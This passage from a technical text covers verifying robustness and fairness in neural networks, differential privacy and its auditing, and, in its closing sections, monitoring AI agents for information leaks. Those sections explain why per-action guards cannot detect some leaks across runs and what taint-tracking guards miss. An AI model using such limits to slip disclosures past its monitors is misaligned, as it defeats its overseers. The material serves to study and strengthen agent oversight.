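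The true maximum is 0.2, so a limit of 0.3 holds, but even this estimate is too high to prove it. Fukuda and colleagues refine such estimates by splitting the problem into cases according to which copy has the larger sum at a chosen neuron. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which x₁ and x₂ are larger in the first copy. Since the inputs are never negative, a is larger by exactly d₁ + d₂.

- If x₁ − x₂ is no larger in the first copy, neither is b, and the output is larger by at most d₁ + d₂ ≤ 0.2.
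- If x₁ − x₂ is larger in the first copy, b is larger by at most d₁ − d₂, and the output by at most 2d₁ ≤ 0.2.

Exchanging the copies gives the same limit in the other direction, so one split is enough to find the exact answer.

TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in 2026, tracks differences and splits the problem in a related way. They tested it on networks that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam (Law), classify particles at CERN (LHC), advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) and recognize a person's activity from wearable sensors (HAR). The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each condition within two hours, and how long each proof took.

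| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of neurons. ACAS Xu took far longer to verify than the larger HAR network, but it has six hidden layers, and HAR's developers trained their network in a way that tends to make verification easier. The guarantees are also narrow. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.001 is 0.05% of the range, and the ACAS Xu proof covers only part of the possible inputs.

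Fukuda and colleagues tested their tool, SABRE, on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits between seven minutes and two hours. An existing tool that estimates differences without splitting solved 115 of the problems. SABRE solved another 204, which left 498 unsolved. For the image classifiers, the "global" robustness tested covers only a small box around one image, so it lies between local and global robustness. In the tests on handwritten digits and photographs, each pixel could vary by at most 12/256 of the brightness scale, and the two images being compared could differ by at most 3/256.

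Global robustness was beyond the verifiers available in 2017, according to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023). But in 2024, Athavale and colleagues verified both robustness and fairness with confidence thresholds, on networks with up to 50 neurons. For confidence above 50%, they proved a credit-risk model fair with respect to gender and age in under 12 seconds each. In a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, changing a defendant's ethnicity could change the prediction even when the model was 96.9% confident. They proved this model fair only for confidence above 99.9%, and the proof took almost three hours.

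Searching for violations can be easier than proving that there are none. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which uses two copies of a network to look for pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute but receive different labels. It finds such pairs well on existing benchmarks, but the number of paths grows too fast with network size for it to prove that none exist in larger networks. Even for requirements on single runs, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verifying networks with more than a few million neurons as still a challenge.

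### Retraining replaces traces

A bank that has proved its model fair will eventually retrain it on new data or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The proof may not hold for the new model. Every 2-safety property survives refinement, but retraining and compression are not refinements in the subset sense.

The system T_f is deterministic, so its only refinement that still accepts every input is T_f itself. If retraining changes the decision for an applicant x from "refuse" to "approve", the new system contains the trace (x, approve), which the old one did not. If the old model refused two applicants who differ only in gender and the new one approves just one of them, that single change makes the treatment of the pair unfair. Retraining can also invalidate a proof of a trace property, because the property may forbid the new trace.

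A proof about the old network carries over to the new one if both give the same label for every input. Their trace sets are then equal, so every hyperproperty of one holds for the other. VeryDiff, the tool TwoSafe builds on, checks for this kind of equivalence, for example after a developer prunes a network by removing some of its weights. It works best when the change is meant to preserve the network's behaviour.

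For numerical outputs, a weaker result is still useful. Suppose the outputs of the old network f and the new network g never differ by more than η on the same input, and f changes by at most δ between nearby inputs. Then

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ δ + 2η.

With δ = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the new network's output changes by at most 0.3. Labels have no such margin, because a tiny change in the output can move an input across a decision boundary.

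One could also try to prove a property in advance for all weights within a certain range, so that small updates would not need a new proof. Wurm shows that this is a harder problem. The unknown weights multiply values that are also unknown, so the conditions are no longer linear, and verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks whose neurons only pass on their sums, for which verification with known weights takes polynomial time.

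*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead makes individual fairness a requirement of training, starting from a model that a verifier has found fair. A bank could use such a method when it retrains, but the guarantee would then come from the new training, not from the proof about the old weights.

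## Differential privacy as a comparison between datasets

Individual fairness limits how differently a model may treat two similar people. Differential privacy sets a comparable limit for a computation over a dataset, such as a count, a survey or the training of a neural network. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result only slightly, so the result reveals little about whether that person took part.

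### The definition

Let M be a randomized algorithm and M(x) its output for the dataset x. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Since x and x′ can exchange roles, the limit applies in both directions. Other versions compare datasets that differ only in the value of one person's record.

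If δ = 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as probable with one dataset as with the other, so every output that is possible with x is also possible with x′. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives an equivalent statement about an observer trying to tell the two datasets apart. Seeing the output multiplies the odds in favour of either dataset by at most e^ε, whatever the observer knew before.

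A positive δ allows exceptions, and it has to be very small. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) discusses an algorithm called Name and Shame, which picks one record at random and publishes it. With 1,000 people, each has a 0.1% chance of exposure, so the algorithm meets the limit with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, even though it exposes someone every time.

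Differential privacy is a hyperproperty of systems whose traces record the dataset, the output and the probability of each step. A single run cannot violate it, because the same output may be just as probable without any one person's data. Probabilistic noninterference (PNI), with the dataset as the secret, is the case ε = δ = 0, which requires each output to have the same probability with or without that data. As with exact global robustness, a chain of small changes links any two datasets, so all datasets would have to give the same distribution of outputs, which would make the output useless. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.11, but 50 people can change it by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148.

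### Randomized response

Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person privately tosses two coins, lies if both show heads, and otherwise tells the truth.

| True answer | Probability of reporting "yes" | Probability of reporting "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| no | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Changing one person's true answer changes the probability of each report by a factor of 3, so this method, called randomized response, satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and δ = 0. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone cheated, a "yes" from that person raises it to 25%, because the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9. A second report with fresh coin tosses could multiply the odds by 3 again, so the two reports together have ε = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20.

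The researcher can still learn about the group. If a proportion p have cheated, the expected proportion of "yes" reports is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" suggests that about 30% have cheated. PNI would require the two rows of the table to be equal. People would then have to lie half the time, and the reports would contain no information.

### Leaving the probability open

Now suppose the specification says only that each person may report the truth or lie. All four combinations of true answer and report are possible, so generalized noninterference (GNI) holds. A programmer can refine this to "always report the truth". The probability of a "yes" is then 1 for someone who cheated and 0 for someone who did not, and the definition requires

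1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No finite ε satisfies this unless δ = 1. Privacy can also be weak when both reports are possible. If people tell the truth 99 times out of 100, ε rises to ln 99 ≈ 4.60.

A specification that fixes the probability of a truthful report at 3/4 excludes these refinements, but differential privacy does not need an exact value. Suppose the specification allows any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and a different one for each true answer. Whatever the programmer chooses, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" both lie between 1/4 and 3/4 in each row. The ratio between the rows is then at most 3 for either answer, so every refinement satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3. Some of these refinements violate PNI, which requires the two rows to be identical.

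### Proofs by coupling

One way to prove such guarantees is to pair the random choices of two runs. A coupling of two random quantities is a joint distribution in which each keeps its own distribution. For example, the program discussed earlier encrypts a message bit m with a fair key bit k by publishing whether they differ. A proof of PNI can pair each run that has m = 0 with a run that has m = 1 and the opposite key. Both runs publish the same bit, and the pairing is a coupling because the opposite of a fair key is also fair. This proves PNI without any calculation of output probabilities.

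For differential privacy, the paired choices may have different probabilities, at a price. The standard example is the Laplace mechanism, which computes an exact result f(x), such as a count, and publishes f(x) + Y. The noise Y has the density

h(y) = (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ),

so a larger λ means more noise. Suppose that one person can change f by at most 1, and let λ = 1/ε. If the count is 100 for x and 101 for x′, pair the noise y in the first run with y − 1 in the second. Both runs publish 100 + y. Since |y − 1| is at most |y| + 1, the ratio h(y)/h(y − 1) is at most e^(1/λ) = e^ε. Every output is therefore at most e^ε times as likely with x as with x′, and the same argument works in the other direction.

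One can verify a whole program by stepping through two copies of it together, as in self-composition. At each random choice, one matches the outcomes in the two copies and adds the resulting privacy loss to a running total. If the copies always publish the same output and the total never exceeds ε, the program satisfies differential privacy with that ε. For example, a program that publishes two counts with a privacy loss of 0.1 each has ε = 0.2. If the matching fails with probability at most δ, the δ term in the definition covers the failures. This reduces the comparison of two distributions to a property of paired runs, which one can prove with an invariant.

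### Checking with a hyperlogic

Probabilistic hyperlogics such as HyperPCTL can state the guarantee directly. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended HyperPCTL to Markov decision processes, with formulas that can add, subtract and multiply probabilities. If F means "eventually", the requirement for randomized response is

∀σ ∀s(σ) ∀s′(σ). (init_s ∧ init_s′) → (P(F yes_s) ≤ 3 · P(F yes_s′) ∧ P(F no_s) ≤ 3 · P(F no_s′)).

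The formula requires that, for every scheduler σ and every two initial states s and s′, each report is at most three times as probable from one state as from the other. The initial states here stand for the two true answers. The specification "may report the truth or lie" violates the formula because one scheduler always reports the truth. The specification with probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4 satisfies it.

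When δ = 0 and there are finitely many outputs, comparing single outputs is enough, because adding their inequalities gives the inequality for every set. When δ is positive, the allowance δ applies to a whole set of outputs, and each additional output doubles the number of sets.

Ábrahám and colleagues made the general problem decidable by allowing only schedulers that use neither memory nor randomness. For a fixed ε with δ = 0, each inequality compares weighted sums of probabilities, so the reward method of Gerlach and colleagues can also check it, and can do so for all schedulers. Both approaches need a finite model, and 1,000 yes-or-no answers already give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible datasets. The coupling proof for the Laplace mechanism covers all datasets at once.

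### Laplace noise on a real computer

The coupling for Laplace noise pairs each noise value y with y − 1. With real numbers, y − 1 always exists, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and lie closer together near zero. Mironov found that this breaks the privacy guarantee.

Programs usually generate Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1, multiplying it by λ and choosing a random sign. After rounding, some floating-point values occur too often and others never occur. Adding the noise to the exact result shifts the missing values, so the impossible outputs differ between datasets. With ε = 1/3 and exact counts of 0 and 1, the output 1.5 + 3 · 2⁻⁵² could come only from the count of 0, and 1.5 + 2 · 2⁻⁵² only from the count of 1.

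This is the refinement paradox in a working program. The ideal mechanism can output any real number, so it can produce every output that the program can. The program only removes some of the ideal mechanism's traces, but this lets an observer rule out a dataset with certainty.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem. In one test Mironov used λ = 10⁶, which should give ε = 10⁻⁶ and almost perfect privacy. A single output still had an almost 40% chance of ruling out one of the two datasets. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available were vulnerable. On one of them, PINQ, he reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries by asking how many records began with each possible sequence of characters. By PINQ's accounting, the queries used a total ε of less than 10⁻⁶.

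Two obvious repairs fail. If the noise is rounded to multiples of 2⁻³² before it is added, two datasets whose exact results differ by 2⁻³³ have no possible output in common. Letting the noise take every floating-point value doesn't work either, because addition can round away the finest digits, so an exact result of 1 can still produce fewer of the values near zero than an exact result of 0.

Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, works as follows.

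1. It limits the exact result to a range from −B to B.
2. It adds Laplace noise, using a carefully rounded logarithm and a random number that can take every floating-point value between 0 and 1.
3. It rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ.
4. It limits the result to the range from −B to B again.

For results that one person can change by at most 1, he proved that this satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹B/λ, provided B is between λ and 2⁴⁶λ. With λ = 10 and B = 1,000,000, the second term adds only about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰ to the ideal value of 0.1. The rounding adds an error of at most Λ/2, which is less than λ.

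Floating-point arithmetic can also let one person change the result by more than the assumed limit. Mironov gives a sum in which increasing one entry by 1 changes the computed total by 129, because the computer then rounds away more than a billion tiny subtractions.

Noise from other distributions has similar problems. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) describes successful attacks on normally distributed noise, including in deep-learning models trained with differential privacy. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* notes that a finite computer cannot represent a sample from a continuous distribution, and proposes a discrete distribution instead.

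### Why post-processing is safe

Anyone may process a differentially private output further without weakening the guarantee, as long as they do not consult the data again. Let g be any function of the output. The event that g(M(x)) lies in a set S is the same as the event that M(x) lies in the set S₀ of outputs that g maps into S. The definition already covers S₀, so

Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S₀] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S₀] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ S] + δ.

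If g itself uses random numbers, the argument applies to each possible value of them.

Post-processing is safe because it applies the same function whichever dataset produced the output. A refinement can settle a choice inside M, where the data are still accessible, so it can settle the choice differently for x and x′. Safety does not depend on whether a step adds or removes traces. Translating "yes" into "oui" is safe even though it produces an entirely new output, while the refinement "always report the truth" destroys the privacy guarantee without adding any outputs.

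The snapping mechanism relies on this difference. Rounding the noisy sum is post-processing because it uses only the sum. Rounding the noise before adding it changes M itself and leaves the exact result visible in the last digits.

### Auditing with a membership test

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on ε for the algorithm it describes. A privacy audit uses experiments to find a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the proved upper bound, the proof or the program must contain a mistake.

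Auditors often use a membership test, which looks at a trained model and guesses whether a particular example was in its training data. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the probability of the guess "member" when the example was there, and FPR the false positive rate, the probability of the same guess when it was not. The test is post-processing of the model, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

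With TPR = 0.6, FPR = 0.1 and δ = 0, ε is at least ln 6 ≈ 1.79. *UniAud* (2025) also lists the corresponding inequality for the guess "not a member". In this example it gives only ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.81, so the auditor would report the larger bound.

The auditor has to estimate both rates and account for sampling error. With one example per run, this takes hundreds of training runs, which is too expensive for large models.

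### One training run

Steinke and colleagues use many examples in a single training run instead of many runs. The auditor chooses m test examples, called canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, she gives each canary a score that tends to be higher for included ones. She guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

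If δ = 0, differential privacy limits how many of these guesses can be right. The coin makes inclusion and exclusion equally likely before training, and the output can change these odds by a factor of at most e^ε. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For ε = ln 3 this is 3/4, the probability of a truthful report in randomized response. Because the coins are independent, the limit holds for each canary even if the guesser knows whether the earlier ones were included. The number of correct guesses out of r is therefore no more likely to reach any given value than if each guess were right independently with this maximum probability. Randomized response reaches this limit, so it is the worst case.

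For example, if ε = ln 3, an auditor who makes 100 guesses has about a 4% chance of getting 83 or more right. An auditor who gets 83 right can therefore reject ε = ln 3 with 95% confidence, apart from a correction for δ.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on DP-SGD, the most common algorithm for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD limits the influence of every training example and adds normally distributed noise. They trained an image classifier on the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, using 5,000 canaries.

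| Proved upper bound on ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The auditor in these tests was powerful, since she saw every intermediate state of the model and could insert canaries that affected training in any way she chose. The audit was weaker when she saw only the final model and used ordinary pictures as canaries, and adding more training data weakened it further. The stated 95% confidence is also somewhat too high, because the team tried different numbers of guesses and reported the best result, as they acknowledge.

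The method requires independent coin tosses for the canaries but assumes almost nothing about the algorithm. This generality makes the bounds loose, because the analysis has to allow for an algorithm that occasionally, with a probability related to δ, reveals many canaries at once. In an idealized test with normally distributed noise and 100,000 examples, the exact value of ε was 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the audit gave a lower bound of only 2.675.

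### Later audits

Better analysis cannot remove all of the gap. Keinan and colleagues describe three algorithms that have no finite ε when δ = 0, although an auditor with one run can do little better than guess at random:

- Name and Shame publishes one record, so the auditor learns nothing about the others.
- All or Nothing publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise nothing. The expected proportion of correct guesses is at most 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% for p = 0.01.
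- XOR publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd. This reveals the last bit to someone who knows all the others, but the auditor's coins have made the others random too.

They prove that these are the only kinds of gap and consider the third a serious obstacle for DP-SGD, where the effects of many examples mix in the same model. Differential privacy protects every person against an observer who may know everyone else's data, whereas a one-run audit measures how well the average canary is protected in a typical output.

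*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin results as a message sent through a noisy channel and derives conditions under which one run is enough. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports tight bounds for "general DP protocols", using a more detailed description of the algorithm's privacy. One run cannot give tight bounds for every algorithm, because a single run of All or Nothing will usually publish nothing. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger membership test and raises the lower bounds by up to a factor of three for auditors who see only the final model.

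Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores directly instead of turning them into guesses. In DP-SGD, a canary's score is a sum over many noisy training steps, so it is approximately normally distributed. They estimate one normal distribution for the included canaries and another for the excluded ones, then calculate the smallest ε compatible with the data. When the proved upper bound on ε was 8, they obtained a lower bound of about 6.7. They report about 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues, and 4.7 for a later method based on the full trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

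The improvement depends on stronger assumptions. The auditor must see the noisy update at every step, each canary must have the largest influence the algorithm allows, and the other training examples must not affect its score. Agrawal and colleagues constructed their canaries to meet the second condition but could check the third only by experiment. If the conditions fail, the result may not be a valid lower bound.

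All these methods require someone to toss the coins before training, which outsiders cannot do for a model that a company has already released. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares examples known to be in the training data with examples known not to be. Without the coins, the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to training. Suppose the known members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. Even if the algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same thing, so that ε = 0, a test can tell the groups apart by their vocabulary, and a naive auditor would wrongly attribute the difference to the algorithm.

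Cebere and colleagues therefore estimate how well each example's features predict whether it is a member, and correct the guesses for this. They obtain lower bounds above zero for an image classifier and for the small language model GPT-2. The corrected audit is valid only if this estimate is accurate enough, and it has little power when the two groups hardly overlap.

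## What one observed action can show about a boundary

Privacy auditors base their conclusions on hundreds or thousands of coin tosses. Someone who supervises an agent, such as the scheduling assistant, often sees only one action and wants to know at once whether the agent has respected a boundary. One action can be enough if the boundary is a rule about single runs. If the boundary limits what the agent's behaviour reveals, the supervisor also needs to know something about the agent's other possible runs.

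### Boundaries as limits on information flow

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch proposes a definition of boundaries meant to cover cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. He wants to apply it to AI safety problems, such as confining an AI system to a few permitted output channels. He divides the world into the interior of a living system, its boundary and its environment. The boundary has an active part, which the interior mainly controls, and a passive part, which the environment mainly controls. These correspond to the system's actions and perceptions.

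With a perfect boundary, all influence passes through these two parts. Critch measures departures from this ideal with conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Let V be the state of the interior, Act and Per the states of the active and passive boundary, and E the state of the environment. At each time t,

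infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Actₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Actₜ, Perₜ),

exfiltration = I(Perₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Actₜ, Perₜ, Eₜ).

The values for different times are then combined, for example by taking their average or maximum.

Infiltration is positive if the environment affects the interior without going through the passive boundary, as when someone edits the assistant's memory instead of sending it a request. A rule that predicts the system's next internal state and action from its current interior and boundary can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is positive if information about the interior gets out without going through the boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* connects exfiltration with privacy.

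We can treat the scheduling assistant and its owner as one system, with the secret bit h in its interior and the outsider in its environment. If the offer counts as part of the active boundary, even {0A, 1B} has no exfiltration, because the outsider learns h only through the offer, which the formula conditions on. The formula counts this leak only if we limit the active boundary to what the owner has agreed to share, namely which slots are free, and treat the offer as part of the outsider's next state. If both values of h are equally likely, the exfiltration is then 1 bit for {0A, 1B} and 0 for {0A, 1A}.

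Not every crossing is a violation. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens according to its own way of making decisions, neither has violated the other's boundary. An owner who agrees to share the free slots permits a crossing in the same sense.

Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution over runs. Each run contributes the logarithm of the joint probability of its secret and offer divided by the product of their separate probabilities. For the run 0A, this is log₂(0.5 / (0.5 · 0.5)) = 1 in {0A, 1B} and log₂(0.5 / (0.5 · 1)) = 0 in {0A, 1A}. The values differ only because of what happens when h = 1. Mutual information also depends on how often each secret occurs. If the owner only ever goes to the dentist, h is always 0 and the exfiltration of {0A, 1B} is zero, although the program still violates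 observational determinism (OD).

### Monitors that see a single run

Suppose a monitor watches one run of a system and decides from that run alone whether to raise an alarm. An alarm is false if the system satisfies the security policy. If the policy is observational determinism (OD), a monitor that never raises a false alarm detects no violations.

The proof uses the earlier observation that, for every trace t, the system {t} satisfies OD. If the monitor raised an alarm on t, it would also raise one when the system was {t}, and that alarm would be false. The monitor therefore cannot raise an alarm on any trace, including the traces of systems that violate OD. The same proof works for generalized noninterference (GNI).

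If a program answers the low input x with the output y, so does a program that ignores the secret and always answers y. An alarm that depends only on the secret, the input and the output would go off for both programs, and it would be false for the second. As before, the argument does not depend on systems like {t}, which nobody could build.

According to Basin et al. (2012), Schneider had earlier shown that monitors that watch a run and stop it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists examples of policies that such monitors can and cannot enforce.

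| Policy | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice can read file F | yes | One read by someone else is a violation |
| No message after reading file F | yes | One such message is a violation |
| Requests are processed in order of arrival | yes | One request out of turn is a violation |
| Every request is serviced | no | The service may still come |
| The value of x is not correlated with the value of y | no | A correlation involves many runs |
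| The average execution time is 3 seconds | no | The average involves many runs |

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply these ideas to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as an email program or a calendar. The usual safeguard is a guard that checks each call separately. Their main example is also a scheduling assistant, which may disclose when its owner is free but not why a slot is busy. Their policy allows exactly the systems T in which, for all traces t and t′,

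if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

In this policy, low(t) contains the low inputs, hi(t) the sensitive information the agent can read, and obs(t) what the agent discloses. The function D extracts the sensitive information the agent may use, here which slots are free, and α extracts the part of the disclosure that matters, such as the slots offered and any reason given. The policy therefore permits deliberate disclosure, much as the weakened form of OD does for a password checker.

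Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it cannot detect any violation of this policy. This holds for any D and α and however the monitor reaches its decisions, so a better language model inside the guard would not help. They stress that the ingredients of the proof are classical and that their contribution is applying them to agents. They also had nine language models judge runs that together violated the policy. The models almost always approved each action on its own, but most flagged the violation every time they saw the runs together. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing guard designs and found none that compares runs, though they relied on published descriptions and did not test the software.

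### Agents that choose at random

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so two runs can differ even if the secret has no influence. This makes OD too strict for such agents. Pandey and colleagues instead require the disclosure to be statistically independent of the secret, given the low inputs and the information the agent may use. This is a form of probabilistic noninterference (PNI).

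One run cannot settle this question either, because for any single observation, there is a safe agent and a leaky agent that both produce it with positive probability. The observation may still be more probable with one agent than with the other, and the size of the difference limits how much an auditor can learn from a single run.

Suppose the auditor knows that the assistant is one of two agents. The safe one tosses a fair coin to choose between slots A and B. The leaky one does the same when h = 0 but offers A with probability 0.6 when h = 1. The auditor sets h = 1, sees one offer and says "safe" or "leaky". Her balanced accuracy is the average of her probability of saying "safe" when the agent is safe and her probability of saying "leaky" when it is leaky.

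Let P be the safe agent's distribution over offers and Q the leaky agent's. If she says "leaky" whenever the offer is in a set S, her balanced accuracy is

½ · (1 − P(S)) + ½ · Q(S) = ½ + ½ · (Q(S) − P(S)).

The largest value of Q(S) − P(S) is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The auditor reaches it by putting into S exactly the offers that are more probable with the leaky agent. No test has a balanced accuracy above 1/2 plus half this distance, and random guessing achieves 1/2. In the example, the distance is 0.1, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.55. An auditor who says "leaky" at every offer of A catches the leaky agent 60% of the time but also accuses the safe agent 50% of the time.

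More runs help if they are independent. The auditor can count the offers of A in n runs with h = 1 and say "leaky" if their proportion is above 0.55. A mistake requires the proportion to miss its expected value by at least 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of this is at most

e^(−2n · 0.05²) = e^(−0.005n),

which falls below 5% at n = 600. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 270 runs are enough. The table gives the corresponding figures for other leaks, always compared with a fair coin.

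| Probability of A when h = 1 | Best balanced accuracy from one run | Runs that bring the error below 5%, by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 600 |
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 2,400 |
| 0.51 | 0.505 | 60,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The auditor needs even more runs if she does not know how the safe agent behaves, since an agent that offers A with probability 0.6 regardless of h would also be safe. She then has to compare runs with h = 0 to runs with h = 1. To detect a difference of 0.1, the same inequality gives about 1,200 runs with each value of h.

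No finite number of runs can detect every possible leak, because a leak can always be too small for the sample to reveal. An auditor can therefore show that a leak is probably below a certain size, but not that it is zero. The calculation also assumes that the agent starts afresh each time, and an assistant that remembers its earlier offers may behave differently in the six-hundredth run than in the first. A single run can replace many only if it contains many independent secrets, like the canaries in a one-run privacy audit.

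### Reading the program

An auditor who can read the program does not have to infer from its actions what it would have done with another secret. The text of {0A, 1B} shows that the offer depends on h, even if h has never been 1. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether its actions depend on the secret. If the statement "set l to h" is added to the end of any program R that does not use the secret, the result leaks h if and only if R halts, and no algorithm can decide for every R whether it halts. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that neither analysing a program nor monitoring its runs can detect noninterference violations exactly.

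Practical analyses therefore reject some secure programs. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Secure Multi-Execution*, also note that these analyses require considerable effort from programmers and have difficulty with exceptions, parallelism and timing. For an agent built on a neural network, the program consists mainly of the network's weights. Such a program can be verified in principle, but the tools that compare two runs of a network have so far handled only networks that are tiny compared with a language model.

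### Stricter rules for single runs

A monitor that observes only one run can still guarantee OD if its designer accepts false alarms. The designer must choose a set U of permitted traces that itself satisfies OD. Because OD is subset-closed, every system whose traces all lie in U then satisfies OD too. For the assistant, U could be {0A, 1A}, so the monitor raises an alarm at every offer of B. This rule catches {0A, 1B} but also raises an alarm for the harmless program that always offers B.

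The monitor's reaction also affects whether h leaks. If the monitor stops {0A, 1B} before an offer of B, the silence still reveals h. Replacing B with A avoids this. A monitor that replaces actions goes beyond Schneider's model, but Basin et al. mention later models in which monitors can insert and suppress actions.

Taint tracking is a more flexible rule of this kind. The monitor labels every secret value and everything computed from it, and blocks labelled values from reaching a low output. If the traces record the labels, the rule is a trace property. A simple version labels only values that the program copies or calculates from a secret. A stricter version also labels every variable that the program assigns under a condition that depends on a secret. The table compares the two versions, with h as a secret bit and l as a public output.

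| Program | Leaks h? | Simple version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| l := h | yes | blocks it | blocks it |
| if h = 1 then l := h else l := 1 | no | blocks it when h = 1 | blocks it |
| if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0 | yes | allows it | blocks it |
| if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 1 | no | allows it | blocks it |

The stricter version cannot follow only the statements that the program executes. Consider "l := 0; if h = 1 then l := 1". When h = 0, no assignment executes under the secret condition, yet the final 0 reveals h. To label l correctly, the monitor needs information about what the program would have done on the other branch, which requires analysing the program text.

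Pandey and colleagues report, citing the developers' analysis, that Fides, a taint-tracking guard for AI agents, blocks explicit flows but not those that arise from an agent's decisions about what to do next. They argue that tracking these decisions too would block nearly every disclosure after the agent has read something it is not allowed to use. The assistant that always offers A would then have to stop making offers once it had read the reason for the busy slot.

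### Replaying with another secret

If the auditor can run the agent again, she can keep the low inputs the same and change only the secret. For a deterministic agent, different low outputs in the two runs prove a violation of OD. She needs control over the secret and a safe test environment, since an assistant that really sends its offers would write to the outsider twice. Replaying also covers only the cases she tries, so she may miss a leak of h that occurs only in response to one unusual request.

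If an agent chooses at random, the auditor can fix the random numbers as well. If both secrets lead to the same output for every sequence of random numbers, the two output distributions are equal and the agent satisfies PNI. The converse fails, because the encryption program with a fair key satisfies PNI but publishes different results for the two messages under any fixed key. For such programs, the auditor has to compare distributions over many runs.

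Pandey and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, in the role of a scheduling assistant. They kept the free slots the same and changed only the hidden reason for a busy slot. They found no leak in 80 episodes, so the leak rate per episode is at most 3.7%, with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but the outputs showed that the agent had offered the same slots under both conditions and that the software had counted a chance difference in wording. The result of an audit therefore depends on which differences the auditor counts as disclosures.

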